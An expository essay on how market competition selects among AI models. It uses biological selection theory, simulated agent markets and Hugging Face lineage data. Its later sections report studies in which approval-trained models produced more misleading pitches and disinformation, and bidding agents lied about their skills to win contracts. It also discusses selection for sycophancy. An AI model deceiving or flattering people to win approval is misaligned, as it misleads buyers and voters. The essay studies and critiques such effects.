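# How fast market competition selects among AI systems, and for which traits

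## What selection among AI systems is, and why its target matters

Selection among AI systems is a change in the mix of AI models in use that happens because the models' traits lead people to keep, buy and copy some more than others. Most of these models are large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Many developers offer them, new models appear every few months, and old ones drop out of use. Biologists and economists developed the theory of selection for other populations, and most of it applies to AI models, though parts of it fit awkwardly. How fast does competition change which AI systems are in use, and which traits does it reward?

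A developer usually trains a batch of variants that differ in size, data or training method, tests them, and releases a few. Each released model is essentially a file of weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that determine how the model responds. Producing that file is very expensive, but copying it is nearly free. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls easy duplication a fundamental fact about AI software, because it lets a developer spread the cost of training over millions of running copies. Customers try the model, compare it with its rivals, and send it more work or less. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone can then download and run the resulting open-weight model or alter it, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. Rivals can also train their own models on the outputs of a better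 one, which is called distillation. Within months, the original developer usually releases a successor built on whatever worked last time and steers its customers to it.

*Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes how customers select among AI models. Someone who prefers an OpenAI model to one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek gives OpenAI revenue, which pays for more of whatever is selling. The choice may also sway other people, and it helps to finance tools built around the model. A happy customer buys the next generation too, and in that sense the model has reproduced. The post argues that this creates selection pressure towards both usefulness and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they would like to hear. It adds that an army would pay for obedience. A satisfied customer rewards usefulness and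 sycophancy at once, so it matters what the customer is satisfied with.

### Lewontin's conditions

In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions. Members of a population must differ (variation). The different kinds must survive and multiply at different rates (differential success). Offspring must resemble their parents in how well they survive and multiply (heredity). Lewontin did not specify a mechanism for this resemblance, so it can come from culture as well as genes.

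AI models readily meet the conditions for selection. The blogger bturtel notes in *Darwin's LLMs* that on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the most popular models have millions of downloads and the least popular have none. Heredity requires only some resemblance between one generation and the next, as the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) observes in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Developers often train a new model from scratch instead of starting from the old weights, but he points out that they still reuse the architectures, data sets and training environments that worked.

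Selection does not require scarcity. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can eat. Neither takes anything from the other, but if one divides faster, its share of the population grows. Demand for AI has similarly been growing, so a model can gain customers every month and still lose share to its rivals. Selection depends on a model's market fitness, meaning how much people use, pay for and copy it relative to those rivals.

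These conditions are easy to meet, though, and selection can be more or less Darwinian. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, makes this point while disputing Hendrycks's further claim that evolution will make AI selfish, but the point holds whoever is right about selfishness. AI development is far from the textbook case. Developers borrow freely from competitors, so lineages mix (a lineage is a model together with the models derived from it or built on the same recipe). Designers make large leaps, where organisms mostly change by small steps. Most importantly, people with some foresight choose the changes, which makes the process closer to dog breeding than to evolution in the wild. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which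 selection arises in open environments without such control.

Luck can also change which AI models people use. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) describes Lewontin's recipe as generally accepted and says that most of the remaining argument is over genetic drift, the biologists' term for change by chance. Drift is common in markets too. A model may take over because it came preinstalled on a popular phone, or because its main rival had a bad week of outages. The mix of models then changes without the market selecting for any trait of the model, and a researcher who looks only at market shares could easily mistake the change for selection.

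### Weights, prompts, products and recipes

It is unclear whether selection among AI systems acts on weights, prompts, products or training recipes. Weights are the natural candidate, because people copy them exactly. Companies also keep and reuse system prompts, the standing instructions they give a model before a conversation starts. Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that developers already run cycles of variation and selection on system prompts, users' prompts and full models. Customers mostly encounter a product, which combines a model with a prompt, tools, an interface and a price. When a developer discards the old weights and trains a new model from scratch, it keeps the recipe, which consists of the data, the architecture and the know-how.

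Philosophers of biology distinguish replicators from interactors. A replicator is whatever makes copies of itself or has copies made of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* defines an interactor as the entity that meets its environment as a cohesive whole, so that some replicators end up with more copies than others. For AI, the product is the interactor, while weights, prompts and recipes are replicators. bturtel uses a finer division and counts particular traits and patterns of weights as the replicators. Because the market selects among whole products, a model is often rewarded or punished for qualities that aren't its own. For example, a customer who leaves because the app is clumsy lowers the market fitness of a model that may be excellent.

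Selection at one level can also work against selection at another. Lewontin describes a mutant particle in the mould *Aspergillus* that multiplies faster than the normal kind inside the cell, but a mould that carries only the mutant dies. The mutant therefore spreads within moulds even though selection between moulds works against it. Something similar could happen at an AI company. The company might release the variant that scores best on an internal test, which is a proxy (a measurable stand-in) for the quality it wants, and then lose customers to a rival whose test scores were lower.

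### The breeder's equation

Suppose customers do favour some trait. How much of it will the next generation have? Animal breeders have a formula for this, which the textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* gives as

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the average of the trait among the chosen parents minus its average in the whole population before selection. R, the response, is the change in the average from one generation to the next. h², the heritability, is the share of the parents' advantage that reaches their offspring. (h² is a single symbol, and the square is a historical convention.) *An exact form of the breeder's equation* defines heritability as the slope of the line that predicts offspring from parents. Heritability therefore need not involve genes, and one can draw the same line for AI models and their successors as for cattle.

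Suppose five models have equal shares of a market but differ in how many tokens they write per second. A token is the unit of text that models read and write, often a piece of a word. Customers like speed and gradually switch to the faster models. Each developer then replaces its model with a successor that keeps only 40 percent of its parent's difference from the average speed.

| Model | Speed (tokens per second) | Share before | Share after | Successor's speed |
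|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20% | 10% | 64 |
| B | 60 | 20% | 15% | 72 |
| C | 80 | 20% | 20% | 80 |
| D | 100 | 20% | 25% | 88 |
| E | 120 | 20% | 30% | 96 |

The average speed starts at 80 tokens per second. Once customers have moved, the average weighted by use is 90, so S is 10. With h² at 0.4, R is 4, and the successors average 84 if they inherit their parents' shares. The other 6 tokens per second that customers selected for came from causes successors could not inherit. Perhaps model E was fast partly because its developer had idle servers in launch week. In breeding, too, the offspring of exceptional parents are generally less exceptional, because a parent's performance is an imperfect guide to what it can pass on.

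The evolutionary theorist George Price found a more general way to state this, which *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) explains. Selection changes the average of a trait by exactly the covariance between the trait and relative success, so the average rises to the extent that units with more of the trait also leave more offspring. In the invented market, a model's relative success is its later share divided by its earlier share (0.5 for A, 1.5 for E), and the covariance between relative success and speed is 10, the same as S. A second term in Price's equation, for transmission, covers all other change, which comes from systematic differences between parents and offspring.

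For AI, that second term is probably the larger one much of the time. If new chips make every successor 20 tokens per second faster, the average now rises from 80 to 104. Price's accounting splits the gain of 24 into 10 from selection and 14 from transmission (20 from the chips minus 6 lost to imperfect heredity). Someone who saw only the two averages might credit customers with a change that came mostly from the chips. Improvement in a trait is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that the market selected for it.

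The size of S depends on how choosy buyers are and how much the models differ. If breeders keep the top 5 percent of a normally distributed population, S is 2.06 standard deviations; if they keep the top 25 percent, it is 1.27. But when the standard deviation is tiny, so is S, however choosy the buyers. If ten models all score within a point of each other on a benchmark, for example, customers have almost no difference in scores to select on.

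Selection for one trait can also change others that tend to occur with it, which biologists call correlated traits. Suppose that, in the invented market, every ten extra tokens per second come with one more mistake per hundred answers. The gain of four tokens per second from selection then brings 0.4 more mistakes per hundred, although no customer wanted mistakes. Correlated traits can just as well change for the better.

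### Selection is not training

Training also runs on feedback. An algorithm repeatedly compares one model's outputs with some standard and adjusts its weights so that later outputs score slightly better. Selection can change the average model in use without changing any individual model, because customers switch from one model to another.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) makes the same distinction for animals. Together, the members of a generation perform many billions of learning steps over their lives, but what they learned is lost when they die. Differences in reproductive success only slightly shift the balance of traits in the next generation. AI differs in an important way, because copying a model's weights also copies everything the model learned, so a habit acquired in training can spread to a million copies within days.

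In practice, developers mix training and selection. A developer that trains twenty variants and keeps the best is selecting internally. One that adjusts its next model to earn more thumbs-up ratings from users is training, even though the ratings come from the market. The difference matters because the signals carry different amounts of information. A developer can trace a thumbs-down to a single answer, whereas a cancelled subscription covers months of answers without showing which were bad.

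### What buyers can judge, and when

Selection among AI systems acts only on differences that affect somebody's choices. Lewontin reports a test-tube experiment in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues grew two strains of RNA, a relative of DNA. Both strains doubled every minute. When the experimenters added a chemical that hinders copying, the ordinary strain took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. If the two started in equal amounts, the mutant would make up about four fifths of the mixture after eight minutes. Without the chemical, its resistance gave it no advantage. Similarly, an AI model gains no advantage in the market from being unusually good at something no customer ever checks.

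Economists sort qualities by when a buyer can check them. Phillip Nelson's *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970) separated search qualities, which a buyer can judge before buying, from experience qualities, which a buyer can judge only by using the product. Michael Darby and Edi Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence qualities, which a buyer cannot judge even after use. Their example was the removal of an appendix, after which the patient feels the same whether or not the organ was diseased.

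A model's price per token is a search quality, since developers publish it. Whether the model explains things clearly is an experience quality, which a buyer can judge after using it for an afternoon. Whether its summary of a 300-page contract includes every important clause is a credence quality, because a client who relies on the summary instead of reading the contract may never learn that it left one out. Which category a quality falls into depends on the buyer. A programmer can judge in a minute code that a shopkeeper has to take on trust.

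Developers know far more about their models than customers do. But in *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that as AI systems grow more complex, even the developers who breed them will have to judge them by their outward behaviour, or "phenotype", and that this limits testing for rare catastrophic failures.

Timing is another factor. Replacement time is how long a model stays in main use before another takes its place. Outcome delay is the time between a model's action and when anyone can see whether the result was good or bad. This delay hardly matters for short-term traits, such as speed, tone and price, which a user or a test can judge within a session or a trial.

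Selection on such traits can go very fast when replacement times are short, because the change depends more on the number of generations than on the number of months. Lewontin cites evening primroses in which one kind of pollen beats another by 2.7 to 1, an advantage that cuts the weaker variant's frequency tenfold in 2.3 generations. If competition among AI models were equally lopsided and models were replaced every four months, the same tenfold drop would take about nine months.

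Suppose that code a model writes on its first day causes trouble nine months later, when the model's second successor is already in use. Whether the fault helps a buyer judge the current model depends on heredity. If 40 percent of a model's peculiarities reach the next generation, as in the invented market, only 16 percent reach the one after, and the fault is a poor guide to the current model. If 90 percent carry over each time, 81 percent survive two replacements, and a buyer would be wise to count the old model's faults against the new one.

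### The case of long horizons

This bears on the argument that reality corrects an AI's competence but not its values. The best-known version is in *AGI Ruin*, a list of dangers by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Roughly, an AI with false beliefs makes predictions that fail, which gives training something to correct, but an AI with the wrong goals can predict everything perfectly and behave well on every test. The researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, quotes Yudkowsky's conclusion: "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." (Alignment here means a match between what a system aims at and what people want from it.) A related essay, *A central AI alignment problem*, predicts that AI will at some point start to work really well far outside the domains it was trained on, and that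 its alignment will not keep up.

Long-horizon competence is a hard case for the first half of that claim. It is the ability to bring about good results over weeks, months or years, including in ways that are hard to check along the way. Because it is a form of competence, real-world feedback should correct it, but that feedback may be too rare and too late to correct much. A model that practises arithmetic can have a million answers checked in an hour, while a model that runs a shop for a year gets one result, which also depends on the weather and the neighbours.

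Competition may supply the results that a single model's experience lacks. A thousand shops run by various models produce a thousand annual results. Owners whose shops lost money try a different model, without needing to understand why the old one failed. Whether this works depends on assumptions about heredity, luck and attention that need testing against actual markets. Even if it does work, running many shops in parallel produces more results without producing them any sooner.

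Economists have treated markets in this way since Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Alchian asked how economists could assume that firms act sensibly when nobody can foresee the future. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road has them can predict where the surviving traffic will be, even though no traveller planned a route. Similarly, firms that happen to make a profit survive, and others imitate them. Alchian did not think this process would find the best course of action, especially when conditions keep changing, because past success is then a poor guide to what will work now.

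Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter developed the idea into a full theory in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They treat a firm's routines, its settled ways of doing things, as its genes. Firms with profitable routines grow, firms with poor ones shrink or look for better ones, and the routines outlast any single product. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent is its recipe. A result that arrives too late to affect the model that caused it can still count for or against the recipe, if the developer changes its recipe more slowly than its models.

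## Simulated markets in which AI agents compete

In a real market for AI, prices, advertising, new chips and rivals' launches all influence customers at the same time, so the effects of selection are hard to isolate. Several research groups have therefore built small artificial markets in which AI agents compete. Each agent is a language model with standing instructions and a task to carry out by itself. The researchers decide what earns money or approval, and can rerun the same market under a different rule.

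### A market of twenty agents

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, set up populations of 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions for pay. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The researchers switched off the model's extended thinking, so any working had to go into the text it wrote.

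Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer also brought a fine of 500. In the token market, there was no fine, but every token of output cost one unit. An agent went bankrupt and left the market when its balance fell below zero. To replace it, the researchers picked at random one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round and had Sonnet 4.6 rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The agents never learned the payment rule or their own results, and they had no memory of earlier rounds. Sonnet 4.6 did not know the rule either, so neither it nor the agents could deliberately adapt to it.

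In the accuracy market, a right answer gains 100 units and a wrong one loses 400, so an agent has to get 80 percent of answers right to break even. To do so in the token market, it has to answer in 100 tokens or fewer. The founding agents got 37 percent of answers right and used about 310 tokens, so in both markets the average founder lost more than 200 units a round and was on course to go bankrupt by round five.

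Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral condition with no payments at all. Each round they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of agents that they also picked at random. They ran each condition ten times, with these average results:

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
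| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

Both markets selected for the trait they rewarded. The token market also sharply reduced accuracy, although no one in it gained from a wrong answer. The agents inherit prompts written in plain English, so readers can see how they changed. Late prompts in the accuracy market contain lines such as "Double-check your calculations", while those in the token market contain "Silence is mandatory".

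The accuracy market reached that point with little turnover. It lost 0.74 agents per round on average, or about 19 over a whole run, which is fewer than one for each of the 20 places. Some founders were already accurate enough to survive, and their copies replaced the agents that failed. The token market lost about two agents per round. Its average agent was still losing 60 units a round at the end, so either the population had not settled or the rewriting kept producing wordy new agents about as fast as bankruptcy removed them.

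Selection may not explain all of the gain in accuracy, because accuracy also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, which had no selection. That rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.117), though it would have passed the usual threshold of 0.05 if Pilgrim and colleagues had not corrected for running twelve tests. The likely cause is the rewriting itself, since a model asked to vary a prompt may tend to add instructions about care and method. In Price's accounting, that would be transmission and not selection. The accuracy market finished 27 points above the neutral condition, about half of its total rise of 57 points. Selection probably accounts for more than those 27 points, because the neutral condition replaced agents nearly three times as often and so gave the rewriting more chances to accumulate changes.

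The comparison strengthens the finding in the token market. If rewriting tends to lengthen answers, selection acted against that tendency and still left accuracy 57 points below its level in the neutral condition.

In 8 of the 10 token runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. But chance alone eliminated about 13 of the 20 founding lineages in an average neutral run, so the loss of most lineages is weak evidence of selection unless one knows how many would have been lost anyway.

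### Correlated response

Accuracy fell in the token market because bankruptcy removed the wordy agents, which were mostly the accurate ones. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between average token use and average accuracy was 0.82, and it was about as strong within each of the three conditions. Sonnet 4.6 multiplies large numbers much better when it writes out the steps.

Biologists call such a change a correlated response. Russ Lande and Stevan Arnold worked out the standard way to calculate it in 1983, and Holsinger (2017), in *Selection on multiple characters*, derives it as an extension of the breeder's equation:

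Δz̄ = Gβ

Here Δz̄ is the list of changes in the average of each trait over one generation. β is the list of selection gradients. Each gradient measures how much relative success changes with one trait while the others stay the same. G is a table of heritable variation, with the variance of each trait on its diagonal and the covariances between traits everywhere else. For two traits, as LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* spells out, the formula becomes a pair of equations:

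Δz̄₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz̄₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

The first term in the top line is the direct effect of selection on trait 1, and the second is the effect that comes through trait 2.

Let trait 1 be tokens per answer and trait 2 be accuracy in percentage points. Suppose the heritable part of token use has a standard deviation of 100 tokens, the heritable part of accuracy has one of 25 points, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Then G₁₁ is 100² = 10,000, G₂₂ is 25² = 625, and G₁₂ is 0.8 × 100 × 25 = 2,000. Suppose also that 100 extra tokens lower an agent's relative success by 0.5, so β₁ is −0.005, and that nobody pays for accuracy, so β₂ is 0. The changes in one generation are

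tokens: 10,000 × (−0.005) + 2,000 × 0 = −50

accuracy: 2,000 × (−0.005) + 625 × 0 = −10

Answers get 50 tokens shorter, and accuracy falls by 10 points.

If buyers also reward accuracy, so that ten more points of it raise relative success by 0.16, then β₂ is 0.016. The new term for accuracy is 625 × 0.016 = 10, which cancels the loss. The new term for tokens is 2,000 × 0.016 = 32, so answers shrink by 18 tokens instead of 50. In this example, a fairly modest reward for accuracy is enough to protect it, but buyers lose most of the reduction in length.

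The formula also implies that the traits that become more common in a market don't reliably show which traits its customers want. Holsinger's notes include a study of 94 bugs that researchers collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm, of which 39 were alive and 55 dead. The survivors had slightly smaller thoraxes than the dead, even though a larger thorax helped a bug survive, other things being equal. Bugs with large thoraxes tended to have large wings, which were a serious handicap. In the same way, a quality could decline among AI models even if every customer wanted more of it, because the models that had more of it also tended to have higher prices.

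Holsinger cautions that long-run uses of the formula assume G stays constant. This assumption is shaky for AI. The link between tokens and accuracy is specific to one model under one set of conditions, and a calculator would nearly eliminate it. Price pressure in real markets gives developers a strong reason to look for ways to break such links. The 0.82 also describes how the agents behaved, whereas G requires knowing how much of that covariation passes from one prompt to the next, which Pilgrim and colleagues did not measure.

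Their experiment has other limits, most of which they acknowledge. It used one base model, one kind of arithmetic problem and at most one priced trait per market, and the agents never traded or talked with one another. The base model may matter a lot. In an earlier experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024), described by Pilgrim and colleagues, agents played a game about giving to others, and only the top half survived each generation. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell among those built on GPT-4o.

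The token market is perhaps best seen as a model of any quality that buyers do not check. A pocket calculator would have been enough to catch the wrong answers, but payment did not depend on accuracy. Long-horizon competence is similarly unchecked when its results arrive after the customer has paid and left. How selection affects it then depends on which visible traits it correlates with. If models that plan well over months also give better answers in an afternoon's trial, selection on the trial will improve both, but if planning well mainly means spending more tokens, pressure on price will tend to reduce it.

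### Audiences that cannot check

Buyers in markets for persuasion may have nothing to check a claim against. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. A model wrote two versions of each message, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different personas, who saw only the two versions, commented on both and picked one.

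El and Zou then trained each model on the versions that the majority preferred. In a variant that they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Finally, each trained model competed against its untrained self on 1,024 new items per task, while GPT-4o compared the messages with the source material and flagged those that misled. Text feedback gave these results:

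| Task | Model | Wins against untrained self | Misleading messages, before to after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% to 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% to 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% to 5.5% |

The paper's headline figures are more dramatic: a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9 percent gain in votes with 22.3 percent more disinformation, and a 7.5 percent gain in engagement with 188.6 percent more disinformation. The sales and election pairs each combine results from different training methods, and the election pair also combines results from different models. Percentage increases also look large when the starting numbers are small. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches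 rose by 40 percent, from about 9 messages in 1,024 to about 13, and the model barely sold more.

Some of the results are still hard to dismiss. Qwen's misleading social media posts nearly tripled as its engagement rose, and election disinformation increased for both Qwen and Llama, despite instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model praised the "soft and flexible silicone" of a watch case whose description never mentioned silicone. Llama's social media posts, however, won more often and misled less. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18 percent on average, but the average change in election disinformation was zero. Competition for approval can clearly increase deception, but the effect seems to depend on the model and the audience.

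El and Zou also checked whether real people share the simulated shoppers' preferences. People preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent, which is very close to the simulated result. But they only compared descriptions and never received a product. A customer who finds no silicone in the product can return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented claims in a way their simulated audience could not.

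The experiment changes a model by training it rather than replacing it with another, so it is not strictly selection. But developers who train on their customers' approval apply much the same pressure. One example from a real product is a GPT-4o update that flattered its users.

Agents have even more to gain from a false claim when they bid for contracts. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 scenarios in which two agents compete for a job. Each bidder has a private profile of its true skills, costs and deadlines. GPT-4o plays both a client, who sees only what the bidders say, and an auditor, who also sees the profiles and counts the false claims. After a session, an agent reviews what happened and rewrites its own instructions.

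Each agent does this only once. No bidder is removed or replaced by a copy of a winner, so the experiment tests individual learning rather than population selection. The paper nevertheless calls deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which normally means that no rare alternative can displace it once everyone uses it. The experiment cannot establish this because it has no population in which an alternative could spread.

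In tests of six models by Ying and colleagues, a single rewrite made agents much better at winning bids. When nothing in the instructions mentioned deception, the models won between 2 and 10 percent of their bids before the rewrite and between 20 and 48 percent after it. The share of sessions with at least one falsehood was already between 84 and 94 percent before the rewrite, and was between 90 and 98 percent after it. The share of turns with deceptive content had more room to grow, and for GPT-5 it rose from 64 to 78 percent.

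It is much less clear that the extra lying won the contracts. In another setting, Ying and colleagues explicitly allowed GPT-5 to deceive. Before any rewrite, it put deceptive content into 78 percent of its turns and won 8 percent of its bids. After the rewrite, without that permission, it deceived in the same share of turns but won 48 percent of its bids, so something other than the frequency of lies must have improved. Ying and colleagues think the agents learned to lie more convincingly. That is plausible, but the agents may also have learned to write better bids.

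A further comparison, between agents steered towards honesty and agents steered towards deception, does not settle this, because steering agents towards honesty did not make all of them honest. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won every bid after the honest steering, but it and Moonshot's Kimi K2 still made more than five distinct false claims per session, compared with fewer than four after unguided rewriting.

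Every session ends when the client picks a winner. The winner never does the work, so it never has to deliver on a false promise. Ying and colleagues list the lack of long-term reputation as a limitation of their study, and it is a large one for judging whether deception benefits agents over a longer period.

### Market share and benchmark scores

Even when buyers can check every answer immediately, market share need not match quality. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026) scored seven models on 500 factual questions and defined each model's "fair share" of the market as proportional to its score. They then let ten simulated users choose among the models. At each step, five of them asked one question each. A user mostly picked the models it preferred, occasionally tried another, and adjusted its preferences based on whether the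 answer was correct.

Six models competed for the first 100 steps, and a seventh joined for the next 100. In one version the latecomer was Qwen3, the strongest model of the seven. In the other it was the middling DeepSeek V3.2. The second half of each run, with all seven models present, turned out as follows:

| Model | Benchmark score | Fair share | Actual share, Qwen3 late | Actual share, DeepSeek late |
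|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 60.2 | 28.9% | 36.0% | 57.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.5 | 20.4% | 29.4% | 15.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 27.7 | 13.3% | 5.6% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.6 | 13.2% | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.2 | 9.2% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.8 | 8.1% | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS | 14.4 | 6.9% | 6.4% | 4.2% |

Part of the gap comes from measuring a model's "fair share" in proportion to its score. A user who only wants correct answers would do best to send every question to Qwen3 rather than divide them between Qwen3 and Kimi K2.5 in proportion to their scores. A good model should therefore be expected to take more than its "fair share". The arrival of a seventh competitor made both markets more concentrated.

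The order in which models arrived also affected their share of the traffic. Users learn about a model only by using it, so a model that gets its first few questions right attracts more questions and more chances to confirm the good impression, while one that starts badly gets few chances to recover. Kim and colleagues call this path dependence. Qwen3 took 57.8 percent of the traffic when it was there from the start but only 36.0 percent when it arrived late against the same rivals. Most of the difference went to Kimi K2.5, which had attracted many users by then.

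Kim and colleagues conclude that newcomers struggle to win the share they deserve in a market that is already concentrated. DeepSeek V3.2 is a poor example of this, since it won about the same share as a latecomer (12.0 percent) as when it was present from the start (11.6 percent). In both versions, it also got more than twice the share of Llama 3.3, though their benchmark scores were practically the same. With ten users and 500 choices in each half of a run, much of this may be chance rather than selection. Real customers also read reviews and ask colleagues, so a strong newcomer does not have to wait for somebody to try it at random.

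## Family trees of two million models on Hugging Face

In the simulated markets, researchers recorded the parent of every prompt. The nearest equivalent for real models is on Hugging Face, where a developer who uploads a model can name the model it came from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) presents family trees built from the records of all 1.86 million public models on the site. The trees leave out closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, but they show variation and heredity among open-weight models in unusual detail.

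### Four kinds of offspring

A developer can turn one open-weight model into another in four main ways. Fine-tuning changes the parent's weights. An adapter leaves those weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. LoRA, the common type, adds the product of two thin tables to a large table of weights. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of "rank" 8 needs about 65,000 new numbers instead of 16.8 million. Quantization stores the parent's weights less precisely so that the model can run on cheaper hardware, and is the closest of the four to copying. Merging combines the weights of several models without further training, so the child has more than one parent.

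The family of IBM's language model Granite 3.1 had 147 members when Laufer and colleagues took their snapshot. The base model's 18 children were 5 fine-tunes and 13 quantized copies. Only two of the children, both fine-tunes, had offspring of their own, and one had far more than the other. The tree had five generations, while some other families on the site have nearly 40.

By February 2026, Hugging Face held 2.56 million models. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) could place about 685,000 of them in a network of descent. It contained roughly 270,000 adapters, 244,000 fine-tunes, 125,000 quantized copies and 14,000 merges, alongside 61,000 base models. Most models had few or no descendants, and a few had very many. This is a kind of differential success, but it doesn't measure market fitness, because a model with no descendants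 may serve millions of people.

Wei and colleagues also asked whether developers build on new variants or go back to the original models. They scored 29,286 models that had both a parent and offspring by what other developers built on in the 90 days after each release. A score of 1 means that they built only on the new model, and −1 that they built only on its parent. The average was −0.53. The measure puts the children of very popular models at a disadvantage, since a popular parent attracts new derivatives regardless of what its children are like. Still, improvements cannot accumulate down a line of descent if most developers go back to the original models.

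### Why siblings resemble each other

To measure family resemblance, Laufer and colleagues treated each model's metadata as its DNA. Metadata are the labels on a model's page, such as its licence, task, languages and software library. They turned each set of labels into a list of numbers, v, that counts how often each term appears and gives rare terms more weight. The similarity of models 1 and 2 is then

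similarity = (v₁ · v₂) / (|v₁| |v₂|)

which is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have no terms in common. Among fine-tunes, members of a family were much more alike than models paired at random. But two siblings were, on average, more like each other than either was like its parent, and five other ways of measuring similarity gave the same broad picture.

Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern, with models resembling their parents more than their siblings. Suppose each trait has a 15 percent chance of changing in each child. A child then agrees with its parent on 85 percent of traits on average, but two siblings both keep the parent's version of only 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72 percent, plus a few traits that they happen to change in the same way. If all the children instead change the same 15 percent of traits in the same way, they still agree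 with their parent on 85 percent of traits, but they agree with one another on every trait. Laufer and colleagues conclude that change between generations is fast and directed.

The licence changed in 15 percent of about 320,000 pairs of parent and child models, usually from a restrictive licence, such as those Google and Meta wrote for Gemma and Llama, to a permissive one, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. Laufer and colleagues could rank the 20 most common licences so that 84 percent of the changes went in the same direction. They found this surprising shift despite Gemma's terms, which require anyone who distributes a derivative to include the agreement, so some of the relabelling may be a breach. They attribute the shift to a pull towards openness that is stronger than the fear of enforcement, but some developers may simply have entered the licence they always use.

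Downloads moved the other way, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). The share going to models with open-use licences declined, mainly in favour of models whose licences have acceptable-use policies. In Price's equation, a change of licence between parent and child counts as transmission, and it is little evidence of which models users chose.

Children also listed fewer languages than their parents and shifted strongly towards English. A parent's model card, which explains what the model is for and how it performs, was about twice as long as its child's. About 30 percent of derivative models had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". These phrases appeared only on fine-tunes and adapters, which suggests that the software used to make them also writes the cards. That software could explain part of the resemblance between siblings,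 because two strangers who use the same tool will get many of the same labels.

### From labels to behaviour

The main limit of the Hugging Face study is that its "genes" are descriptions of models, not their weights or behaviour. A developer can change a licence label without changing the weights, or retrain a model to flatter its users and leave the labels as they were. A shorter list of languages doesn't show that a model handles fewer of them. Parentage is also uncertain, because developers report it voluntarily and Hugging Face has no way of verifying it, as Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) note in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*.

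A model's behaviour does reflect its ancestry, though. Ogawa and colleagues fine-tuned 25 small family trees of models, then tried to reconstruct them without looking at the weights. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to the examples it trained on, and models fine-tuned from it keep some of that increase. Using the training examples to measure this increase, they identified the right parent 74 percent of the time, compared with at most 17 percent by guessing. Another method, *LLM DNA* (2025), builds a tree from models' responses and generally recovers the known order of descent, such as Llama 2 before Llama 3.

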